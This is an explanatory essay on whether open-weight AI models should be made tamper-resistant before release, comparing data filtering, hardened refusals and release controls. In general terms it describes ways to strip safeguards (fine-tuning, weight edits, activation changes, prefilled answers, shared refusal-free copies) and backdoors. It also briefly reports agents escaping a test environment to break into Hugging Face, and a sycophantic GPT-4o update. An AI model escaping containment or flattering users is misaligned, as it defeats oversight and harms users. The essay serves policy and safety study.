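# Should open-weight AI models be made safe before release, given that anyone can modify them afterwards?

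## What changes when a model's weights are public

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. People can use a closed-weight model only through its developer's service, usually a chat website or a connection for other companies' software. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed-weight models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Z.ai have published open-weight models, and OpenAI has released both kinds. Closed-weight models held the top eight places on one leading comparison of language models, with open-weight models only a few months behind, according to an October 2026 article in MIT Technology Review summarised by the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026).

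Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that publishing weights lets researchers and small companies study and adapt models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the developer gives up most of its control over what happens to the model. Anyone can switch off the protections around it, retrain it and share the result, and nobody can recall the copies. Some people conclude that the developer must build safety into the model before releasing it. Others conclude that the decision to release matters more, or that protection belongs outside the model altogether. Judging between these views requires knowing which protections are part of the published file, and that depends on how developers build these models.

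### Weights, pretraining, safety training and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Text enters as numbers, each layer transforms them, and the last layer predicts the next fragment of text. The model writes by repeating this process. An open-weight developer mainly publishes a very long list of weights. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of 60.8 GiB (about 65 gigabytes), small enough to run on a single data-centre chip.

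Training sets a model's weights automatically. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and the developer's software adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for a leading model. Training gpt-oss-120b, a smaller undertaking, took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 240 years on one chip. Nearly all of a model's knowledge of chemistry, programming or Portuguese comes from pretraining. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has little tendency to behave like an assistant.

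Further training supplies that tendency. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) briefly describes how the company does this. Engineers first train the base model on a broad set of ideal responses. They then rate responses the model writes and adjust its weights to make highly rated responses more likely. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to refuse many kinds of requests, including those for illicit advice, and to keep refusing when a user tries to talk them out of it.

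Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. A clinic might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a language that the developer neglected. Safety training works the same way, using examples to make small adjustments to the weights. Much of the difficulty with open-weight models arises because anyone who has the weights can use this technique to remove refusals as effectively as the developer used it to instil them, at a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining.

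### Three meanings of "starting configuration"

A model's starting configuration is the state in which its developer releases it. The phrase can refer to what the model knows, the refusals it learned in safety training, or the filters and default instructions that come with it, so people who argue about whether the starting configuration matters often mean different things.

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, so anyone who downloads them gets that knowledge, along with any gaps in it. A developer can create such gaps by data filtering, which means removing text on a dangerous subject before pretraining so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, reusing filters from the earlier GPT-4o to remove hazardous biosecurity material in particular. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation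 Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.ai, explains that this is attractive because a later user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never acquired. The user would have to teach it to the model or supply it from elsewhere.

Trained refusals are also stored in the weights, so anyone who runs the model unaltered will encounter them. But refusal training leaves most of the model's underlying knowledge in place. A model that declines to describe a dangerous procedure may still be able to describe it, in which case removing the refusals is enough to get the description. These refusals can be fragile. The University of Waterloo reported in *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) that researchers working with the safety group FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested.

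Filters and default instructions are separate from a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. A filter is a separate program, often a small model itself, that reads requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. Default instructions are text that the service places before the user's message. An open-weight developer can publish both with the weights, which helps businesses that want a safe product, but anyone who doesn't want them can leave them out. OpenAI's model card warns that some developers and companies will have to add safeguards to match the protections on OpenAI's service.

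OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize system instructions over the application developer's, and the developer's over the user's. This ranking is in the weights, but the person running the model on a private machine writes the system instructions. The training that protects OpenAI's rules on its own service therefore gives the same priority to the rules of whoever runs a downloaded copy.

Tse and colleagues at one point call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. That is a little too strong, since they elsewhere rank data filtering among the most durable defences, and its effects are also part of the released weights. But they are right to separate mitigations built into the weights from those that depend on whoever runs the model. Hardening, which means changing a model before release so that it is harder to use for harm afterwards, can target what the model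 knows and what it refuses, but it cannot make anyone who runs the model install a filter.

### What a developer can still do after launch

Closed-weight developers rely heavily on external safeguards, which are protections outside the weights. They can do so because every request passes through their own computers.

| Control after launch | Closed-weight developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
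| Filter | Screens requests and answers on its own servers | Can publish a filter, which users may leave out |
| Monitor | Sees how customers use the model and can look for patterns of abuse | Sees nothing of private use and can study only public copies |
| Ban | Can check who customers are, limit their use and close accounts | Has no accounts to close |
| Patch | Replaces the model for everyone at once | Can publish a new version, which users may ignore |
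| Withdraw | Stops serving the model | Can take down its own download page, while existing copies keep working |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last two rows with two OpenAI releases. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic. By OpenAI's account, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the default instructions, which quickly removed much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That August the company published gpt-oss-120b, which users were soon downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could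 have published a corrected version and urged people to switch, but it could not have recalled the copies they had already downloaded.

Nobody found such a fault in gpt-oss-120b, so the comparison concerns what OpenAI could have done about one. It also shows closed-weight release at its best, because everyone wanted the flaw fixed and the company was willing to fix it. Even then, the controls repaired the damage but did not prevent it. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem, and the company launched the model even though a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Users had the flawed model for several days.

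Developers' control over closed-weight models has other gaps. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and Casper and colleagues note that several published demonstrations of tampering used these services. Someone could also steal a closed-weight model, which would put it in much the same position as an open-weight one, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

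A few weaker controls remain for open-weight models. Hosting sites can delete a model or an altered copy, which stops many casual users but does little against someone who has already saved the file. Developers can also forbid harmful uses in the licence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that this achieves much, and point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Publishing the weights also cannot be undone, whereas a developer that starts with a closed-weight model can still publish them later.

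### The larger attack surface

Users of any model, closed-weight or open-weight, can try to word a request so that it gets past the safeguards. People who have the weights can also try several other methods. Most are forms of tampering, which means any change to a released model's weights or internal activity that weakens its safeguards.

The most direct way to get past a public model's safeguards is to change its weights. Fine-tuning is the best-studied method, but people also edit weights, remove some of them, compress them or merge two models, and each of these can damage safeguards. Casper and colleagues observe that tests of tamper resistance have focused on fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well a hardened model would resist the other methods.

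People who run a model on their own machine can also read and change its internal activity, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes a text, without changing the weights. A hosted service normally gives its customers no access to these numbers.

Public weights also give users more control over the text that goes into and comes out of a model. A company running a closed-weight model puts its own instructions before the user's message and decides what happens to the reply. Someone running a downloaded copy controls everything the model reads, and can write the start of the answer for the model to continue. Doing so doesn't change the model itself, so a safeguard that resists retraining offers no particular protection against it.

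If the developer has kept dangerous knowledge out of the weights, a user may be able to supply it by giving the model a document or a search tool. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answer. To their knowledge, nobody had tested whether a large model that lacks such knowledge but has a search tool does as well on long, realistic tasks as one that has the knowledge. Human experts search better than novices, which gives some reason to expect a difference.

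People who modify an open-weight model can also share their modified copies. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse such a model into four tiers: ordinary users who never work with the weights directly, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the original developer. They argue that the links between the tiers matter more than any single tier, because a capable team can remove the safeguards once and publish a copy for ordinary users to download. Michigan Public, in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one technique for removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024.

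People who use an already altered copy of a model don't have to modify it themselves, but they still need the computing power to run it. The largest open-weight models need a lot, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from frontier releases to come mainly from well-resourced actors. That barrier is lower where people can rent the machines. Bengio and colleagues also warn that malicious users can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed-weight ones.

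No known defence closes these routes completely. Casper and colleagues grant that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Tamper resistance is therefore a measure of how much tampering a safeguard withstands while the model stays useful. Developers can at most hope to make harmful changes too slow, expensive or difficult for most people who would attempt them.

### Malicious and accidental tampering

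People often weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, because training it for one task changes weights that its other behaviour depends on. A firm that adapts a model to answer questions about its products may end up with one that refuses less than the original. Özcan and colleagues add that such failures can go unnoticed because standard tests often miss them.

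Accidental and deliberate weakening of a model call for different remedies. A firm that has weakened a model by accident would welcome a warning, a better test or a ready-made filter, and would probably install a patch if it heard of one. These measures do not stop someone who weakened the model on purpose. Tse and colleagues see some value in shipping filters with open-weight models, even though anyone can disable them, because they help to prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users. Evidence that a safeguard fails under deliberate attack therefore does not show how well it works for ordinary users.

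Accidents can also spread when no one has tampered with a model. When many products are built on the same few open-weight models, they inherit the same flaws, and a fix reaches only the products whose makers choose to adopt it.

### The threats

The most serious concern is that widely available weights could help non-experts design, produce or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA warned in *Public Safety*. NTIA's second concern was that hackers could use models to find and exploit software weaknesses automatically. The knowledge involved in hacking is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A security team looking for flaws in its own systems needs much the same skills as an intruder.

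Other threats need far less expertise. Offenders use altered open-weight image models to produce synthetic child sexual abuse material, and Casper and colleagues describe these models as the most common tools for doing so. Fraudsters can generate scams and blackmail material. In *Guardrails Under Test*, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point raises the possibility that terrorists could turn to open-weight models whose safeguards have been removed. Propaganda and disinformation also become harder to trace, because a closed-weight service can mark its output as machine-made, but the user of a downloaded model can remove the marking.

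Backdoors differ from the rest in that the victim is the person running the model. A backdoor is a concealed behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Open-weight models often pass through many parties, sometimes in several countries, each modifying the previous party's copy and publishing the result. Any of them could insert a backdoor, and Casper and colleagues note that such long supply chains also make it harder to establish who is accountable for the harm.

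Tse and colleagues' list omits the familiar fear that AI systems might escape human control. They found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this more likely than closed-weight release does, and say they will add it if such evidence appears.

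## The case for building safety in before release

The argument for building safety into a model before its developer publishes the weights runs roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out external safeguards such as filters and monitoring.
2. Anyone who can fine-tune that copy can undo ordinary safety training.
3. The developer cannot recall or repair copies that other people hold.
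4. Therefore only protection that sits in the weights and withstands tampering can still restrain someone who wants to misuse the model, and the developer has one chance to put it there.
5. Protection of this kind works well enough to justify its costs.
6. Therefore developers should build it in before release.

Papers that propose such protection usually open with some version of the first four steps. Their experiments are meant to establish the fifth step, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

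### Testing the premises

*TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for tampering, argues that open-weight models can be protected only by safeguards built in before release. Defences that act during or after fine-tuning need someone who controls the fine-tuning. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has that control, but nobody has it over people who train a downloaded model on their own machines. According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models similarly encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on telling later users about the risks, because developers can hardly monitor these models after release.

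The ease of removing external safeguards matters only for people who want to remove them. For a business that would rather keep a filter, built-in protection is one of several options.

Supporters want new methods because fine-tuning can remove the refusals that ordinary safety training produces. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which a handful of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, broke such refusals.

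Building safety in before release is urgent because developers can't recall copies afterwards. If they could, they could release a model, watch for problems and fix them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Developers do get further chances to improve safety, since they keep publishing new versions and many users move to them. But someone intent on misuse can keep the old copy, so a better-protected successor helps only as the old model falls behind in capability.

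The argument also applies to models that developers don't plan to publish. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) advise developers to assume that weights will get out eventually. Someone leaked Meta's Llama model online, for example, even though Meta had restricted access to it. Henderson and colleagues therefore want the weights to be as harmless as possible, as a "last line of defense" behind access controls and licences.

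Someone could accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. Even if built-in protection is the only kind that could work, it may be that nothing works, and the sensible response might then be to withhold dangerous models or to put defences elsewhere in society. The fifth step rules that out, but how strong the case for it must be depends on what the developer would otherwise do. If the developer is going to publish the model regardless, a safeguard that takes little effort and stops some people is better than none. But if the developer would publish the model only because of the safeguard, the safeguard must reduce the danger to an acceptable level, which is much harder to show.

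Supporters make both modest and ambitious claims about built-in safety. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make the modest claim that data filtering is a "promising layer of defense". Tamirisa and colleagues come closer to the ambitious claim when they describe their goal as "enabling the safe release of open-weight LLMs". Henderson and colleagues warn that developers may become over-confident in such mechanisms. Over-confidence would do the most damage where developers would not have released the model without the mechanism.

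*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines a successful defence as one that resists harmful training, keeps the model's performance on other tasks stable, and works against harmful data that differs from the examples the developer used to build the defence. Ideally, honest users should also be able to fine-tune the protected model about as quickly as an unprotected one. The paper calls resistance "strong" if *f*(*M*ₜ, *D*) ≤ φ for every *t*, where *M*ₜ is the protected model after *t* steps of training on harmful data *D*, *f* is its score on the harmful task, and φ is the highest score the developer will tolerate. This condition must hold however many steps the attacker takes. No known method meets it, so the practical question is how much resistance short of that is worth having.

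### Two programmes: durable refusals and missing knowledge

Researchers try to build safety in either by making refusals hard to remove or by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model, and these two approaches fail in different ways.

Hardening a model's refusals leaves its knowledge in place but changes how its weights respond to further training. Usually, the training program fine-tunes the model as an attacker might, measures how well the attack worked, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Henderson and colleagues tried this on a very small model. Tamirisa and colleagues extended the idea to a modern language model with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They reported that it resisted tampering much better than earlier methods but somewhat reduced the model's general ability.

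Data filtering aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model so that an attacker can't recover it by removing safeguards. EleutherAI, which led the *Deep Ignorance* paper with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, writes in its summary of the paper that even a model that never refuses is "unlikely to be helpful if it is entirely ignorant of dangerous knowledge". Rathi and Radford (2026) similarly argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that an ability already in the base model is "extremely hard to remove". They regard safeguards added afterwards as part of a perpetual cat-and-mouse game.

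Some methods fall between the two programmes. Unlearning has the same aim as filtering, but it is further training intended to remove a subject from a model that has already learned it. Often it only hides the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR both to refusals and to unlearning in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a result for "TAR" may refer to either use.

The two programmes also suit different harms. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific or technical facts, because a model learns these from a small part of its training text. They do not expect it to work for "propensities", such as writing abuse or going along with harmful requests, which need no specialised knowledge. A developer cannot filter out the ability to write threatening letters without also removing the ability to write ordinary ones. A developer that wants built-in protection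 against scams and harassment therefore has to rely mainly on refusals. Hacking is difficult for both programmes because the knowledge it requires also has legitimate uses.

Filtering affects honest specialists more than other users. A model with hardened refusals may be overcautious about a virologist's questions, but a filtered model may lack the information needed to answer them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed-weight developer could give trusted users a database of the missing material. An open-weight developer that published such a database would give it to everyone.

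Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so only the original developer can do it, and Casper and colleagues note that developers may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run. Hardening can start from a finished model, as TAR did with one of Meta's. Yet filtering appears to be more common. In the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, Casper and colleagues found some safety-related selection of training data mentioned for six, although in some cases this concerned later training and not pretraining. They found no mention of training for tamper resistance. Developers may have taken measures they didn't document, but outsiders have no evidence of these to assess.

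### Why supporters want it

Most supporters of built-in safety also want open-weight models to exist. Yarin Gal, senior author of *Deep Ignorance*, describes the goal in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* as "models that we can distribute to all without raising risks of misuse". In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a talk about the TAR paper, Mazeika (2024) credits open weights with spreading the benefits of AI and speeding up safety research. He also points out that publishing a model gives it to everyone, "including terrorist groups and death cults". He sees tamper resistance as a way to avoid having to choose between sharing those benefits and preventing misuse.

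There are legal and political reasons too. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers have a duty under tort law to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a company whose model is easy to adapt for serious harm could be liable. Henderson and colleagues expect regulators to restrict access to open models if people regularly adapt them for harm, and want to give regulators another option. Casper and colleagues also hope that better safeguards will help avoid a backlash against open weights.

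Built-in protection could also help people who don't intend any misuse. EleutherAI says safeguards borrowed from closed-weight services are "trivial to bypass via finetuning, even accidentally". In its experiments, harmless fine-tuning undid the safeguards used for comparison but did not restore the knowledge filtered out of the training data. So a hospital or software company that adapted such a model would not expose its users to that knowledge by mistake. A separate filter could also help these organisations, but each would have to remember to install it.

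Filtering can also take little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues report that theirs used less than 1% as much as training the model. A list of suspicious terms cleared about nine in ten documents, so a small classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) had to process only the rest. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips. Its computing power should be a smaller share of training's for a larger model trained on the same text, because training takes more as the model grows and filtering doesn't. These figures exclude the value of harmless text removed by mistake and the cost of starting again if the filter lets too much through.

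Researchers sometimes claim more for filtering than the evidence supports. In the Oxford announcement, Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". EleutherAI more carefully reported that further training on the missing subject raised the scores of all the models, although the filtered ones stayed below the unfiltered one.

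### Raising the cost of misuse

Casper and colleagues concede the main objection: "With enough fine-tuning on enough data, safeguards for any model can be undone." The concession carries weight because it comes from people who build these defences. Casper and O'Brien also led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, and their co-authors include Peter Henderson and Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the TAR paper.

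Supporters reply that a barrier can be useful without being unbreakable, as long as getting past it takes more resources than most attackers can or will spend. EleutherAI therefore claims tamper resistance for its filtered model, not "tamper-robustness". It doesn't expect the model to withstand unlimited training on good data, but hopes the protection will be "sufficient for data-scarce actors".

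Henderson and colleagues had already proposed a way to measure such a barrier. A published model is valuable to an attacker because it offers a head start over an untrained network, and they define that head start in two ways:

- **Data advantage** = the best score an attacker can reach from the published model with *n* examples, minus the best score from an untrained network with the same examples.
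- **Compute advantage** = the computing needed to reach a given score from an untrained network, minus the computing needed from the published model.

If both fall to zero for a harmful task, the attacker might as well start from scratch. Hardening doesn't need to achieve more than that, because an attacker can always do so. Tamirisa and colleagues use the same limit when they assume that an attacker will not spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining cost. However, their tests mostly involved hundreds of fine-tuning steps, a tiny amount of work compared with pretraining. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) also aims to slow down an attacker with a limited training budget.

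Even supporters disagree about whether developers can make safeguards hard enough to remove. Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear that developers can create a meaningful barrier to modification, since thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing required is a weak obstacle, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run several thousand.

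O'Brien and colleagues place more hope in the difficulty of obtaining data. The research collection they used to test their models contained 24,453 documents on harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology, and its makers reported spending more than $200,000 on the datasets and accompanying tests. O'Brien and colleagues infer that a suitable collection could require tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time, and that truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble. This is plausible but uncertain, because the $200,000 also paid for exam questions that an attacker wouldn't need, and they acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a collection affects what a model learns from it.

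Because people can share altered copies, a safeguard has to stop the most capable person who is willing to break it and publish the result. This weakens the case for hardened refusals in particular, since many hobbyists want a model that never refuses and are happy to share one. Far fewer people have the expertise to teach a model about biological weapons and also want to publish it. Of two safeguards that are equally hard to break, the one that withholds knowledge may therefore protect better than the one that trains the model to refuse.

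Casper and colleagues still think the work is worthwhile, although they admit that companies have little incentive to fund it and that researchers risk a lot of effort for limited reward. They expect each imperfect measure to reduce some harm or provide some information, and several together to do considerably more. The benefit of hardening a model also depends on what other models are available. Henderson and colleagues observe that restricting access to one model achieves little if an equally capable one is freely available. Hardening has the same limitation, since an attacker can switch to a comparable model if its safeguards are weaker.

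## The case for relying on the release decision instead

Other researchers and developers see the weaknesses of built-in protection as a reason to rely on the release decision instead. If a developer can't be confident that a safeguard in the weights will survive, the last thing it fully controls is whether, when, and to whom it releases the model. On this view, hardening may still be worthwhile, but nobody should publish a model that would be unacceptable if the hardening failed.

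### The attacker moves second

The main argument is that the attacker acts after the developer. As *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) explains, the developer has to commit to a defence before publishing the weights and can't change it afterwards. The attacker can then study the finished model and decide how to train it and for how long. Training for longer when building the defence doesn't remove this advantage, because the attacker can still exceed whatever amount of training the developer prepared for. A durable defence therefore has to hold against more training than its makers used to build and test it.

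A model's makers have to guess what an attacker will do. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that each assumes a limited attacker, for instance one who changes the weights only slightly or trains only briefly. A real attacker doesn't have to stay within these limits. The researchers tested six of the defences on four models by letting harmful training continue, and in all 72 runs the protected model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. One defence did keep one model's harmfulness low throughout, but that model was also markedly less capable than the unprotected version. The tests also had a fixed length, so they can't show whether this defence would survive longer training.

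The argument is weaker against data filtering, because moving second doesn't supply the data an attacker would need to restore the missing knowledge.

### Weights that stay public for years

An attacker can also wait for better methods. The published file stays the same while training techniques improve and computing gets cheaper, so a safeguard must withstand methods invented after release as well as those already known. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) adds that users have less reason to install safety updates for a model than for ordinary software. A software patch usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety patch for a model often removes something the model could do, so even harmless users may prefer the old version.

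Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, shows how much an existing model can gain from further training. Z.ai writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. GLM-5.2 was already an open-weight model, so anyone who had judged its release by the lower score would have underestimated what the model could be trained to do. However, most attackers don't have the staff and computing power of a major developer like Z.ai.

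Better software around a model may have a similar effect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Willison (2026) quotes the security specialist Thomas Ptacek, who believes an open-weight model from 2025 could do much the same with purpose-built hacking software, though this is his opinion and not an experimental result.

Waiting to release a model also helps defenders. Seger and colleagues expect some models to become safe to publish as society grows more resilient and safety methods improve. A developer that has kept the weights private can still use what it learns in the meantime.

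### Withholding models above a set capability level

In the simplest form of release control, developers keep a model's weights private if its dangerous capabilities exceed a set level. Seger and colleagues made an early and detailed case for this in 2023. They accepted that open release had so far brought substantial net benefits, and that existing models arguably weren't capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they expected some future models to be too risky to publish, "at least initially".

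Seger and colleagues also address a common defence of open software, that publishing code helps defenders more than attackers. Drawing on work by Shevlane and Dafoe, they explain that this is often true of software because attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, and the fix is usually quick, complete and easy to distribute. Faults in a large model are harder to trace, and repairs tend to be partial. Seger and colleagues therefore tentatively conclude that publishing highly capable models will tend to help attackers more than defenders.

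Some developers now set their own thresholds. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff rate a model's risk before adding safeguards. If the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of biological weapons, Meta will deploy it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate" or lower. Meta applies the same standards to open and closed releases, so it could still publish a high-risk model, but only with safeguards that work even though users are free to remove them. Tse and colleagues want a lower threshold for open-weight models. They argue that an ability that is tolerable in a monitored service may be too dangerous in a model anyone can download, because more people can exploit it and nobody supervises them.

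A release threshold needs a reliable test of a model's abilities, and developers have misjudged their own models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected.

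The choice of measure can matter as much as its accuracy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a score of 32.2% on ExploitBench for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. When the US and UK governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3, it did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed-weight models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 could fall on either side of a threshold, depending on which result its developer used. Developers generally make that choice themselves. They measure safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results (CTC Sentinel, 2026).

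Supporters of thresholds can reply that uncertainty should count against release. OpenAI reasoned similarly in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it alerted the public to a forthcoming model because it could not "rule out" critical hacking capabilities. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* defends the opposite rule, that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. The two sides disagree about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty. A developer can correct a needless delay but not a mistaken release, which favours caution for the most severe harms. But caution deprives people of a model they would have used, and if better tests never arrive, a model withheld "at least initially" could be withheld permanently.

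Withholding weights also concentrates power. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, regards control by a single entity as AI's biggest risk, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only open weights make an AI truly the user's property, whereas people use a company's service on the company's terms. It also acknowledges that open weights help criminals by making gatekeeping impossible.

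Seger and colleagues answer that developers can share many of the benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers and auditors special access or giving the public a say in how companies develop and govern AI. This is only a partial answer, because whoever grants the access can usually withdraw it. Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who holds power and leaves aside whether people can control the systems at all. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a July 2026 analysis, suggests that both camps may be right about the effects of release. It finds that publishing weights can narrow the gap between well-resourced and weaker groups while increasing total dangerous capability.

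Zuckerberg's own position allows for release control. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. When he announced new open-weight models in August 2026, he said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models met them.

### Judging the model without its safeguards

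Another approach is to assume that someone will remove every safeguard, then decide whether what remains is acceptable to publish. Thinking Machines describes using this test for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company argues that refusals cannot be a "durable safeguard" once the weights are public, so its researchers trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. These versions did about as well as existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that publishing the originals was unlikely to add material risk. OpenAI had run its own worst-case tests before releasing gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers in general take this approach and measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights.

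Under this rule, hardened refusals don't affect the decision but data filtering can, although testers would also have to try teaching the model what was filtered out. Thinking Machines is interested in filtering but considers its value an open question, since a capable model might infer what the developer removed. Someone can therefore rely on the release decision and still favour filtering as a way to build in safety.

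Like the people who build defences, the testers have to stop at some point, and a later attacker can go further or use methods that didn't exist at the time of the test. The test still avoids giving the developer credit for safeguards that may not last.

The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. Thinking Machines asked mainly whether Inkling would add to the risk from models people could already download, so the standard loosens each time another developer releases a more dangerous model. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even when each one looks acceptable. They want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically and move the threshold if necessary.

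### Releasing in stages

Developers can also widen access gradually. Thinking Machines proposes starting with a limited group who use the model through the company's service, then opening monitored access to the public, and eventually publishing the weights. Before publication, the company can let customers fine-tune the model without giving them the weights. Each stage gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer see how people misuse the model while intervention is still possible. Thinking Machines stresses that the sequence need not end with open weights.

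This approach is easy to combine with a risk threshold. Tse and colleagues recommend full release for models whose risk would remain broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, restricted or staged release for models in a middle band of risk, and no release for models above that band. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly favours stricter conditions for more advanced systems.

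Z.ai tried a short version of staging with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, which suggests how defenders might benefit from early access. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, present the release as a practical example of staging.

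A delay like this protects people only to the extent that defenders can use the time. Two weeks may be enough to repair some software, but it is very little time to strengthen defences against a biological attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen a more lasting restriction by requiring organisations to register to use their models that are best at exploiting software.

A developer could also let only approved users download the weights. This keeps many of the benefits of an open-weight model, but every recipient has to keep the file private, and Meta's Llama leaked under such an arrangement. A developer that withholds a model altogether must still keep the file secure, and Meta plans to tighten access to the weights of models it rates as high-risk.

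### When rivals publish anyway

One developer's restraint may achieve little if another publishes an equally capable model. The safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed-weight models on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Zuckerberg has also complained that US "restrictions" benefit "foreign labs" (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*).

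Supporters of release control can answer that a delay of a few months matters if defenders use the time, and that restraint matters most for the developer with the most capable model. Tse and colleagues accordingly reserve the most intensive checks for open-weight releases that would exceed the best closed-weight models, and require much less for releases well below that level. The objection applies equally to hardening.

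Common rules would reduce the problem, but existing ones are weak. A June 2026 executive order directed US agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this review should cover open-weight models, which it apparently excludes. Even if it did, Chinese developers could decline to take part.

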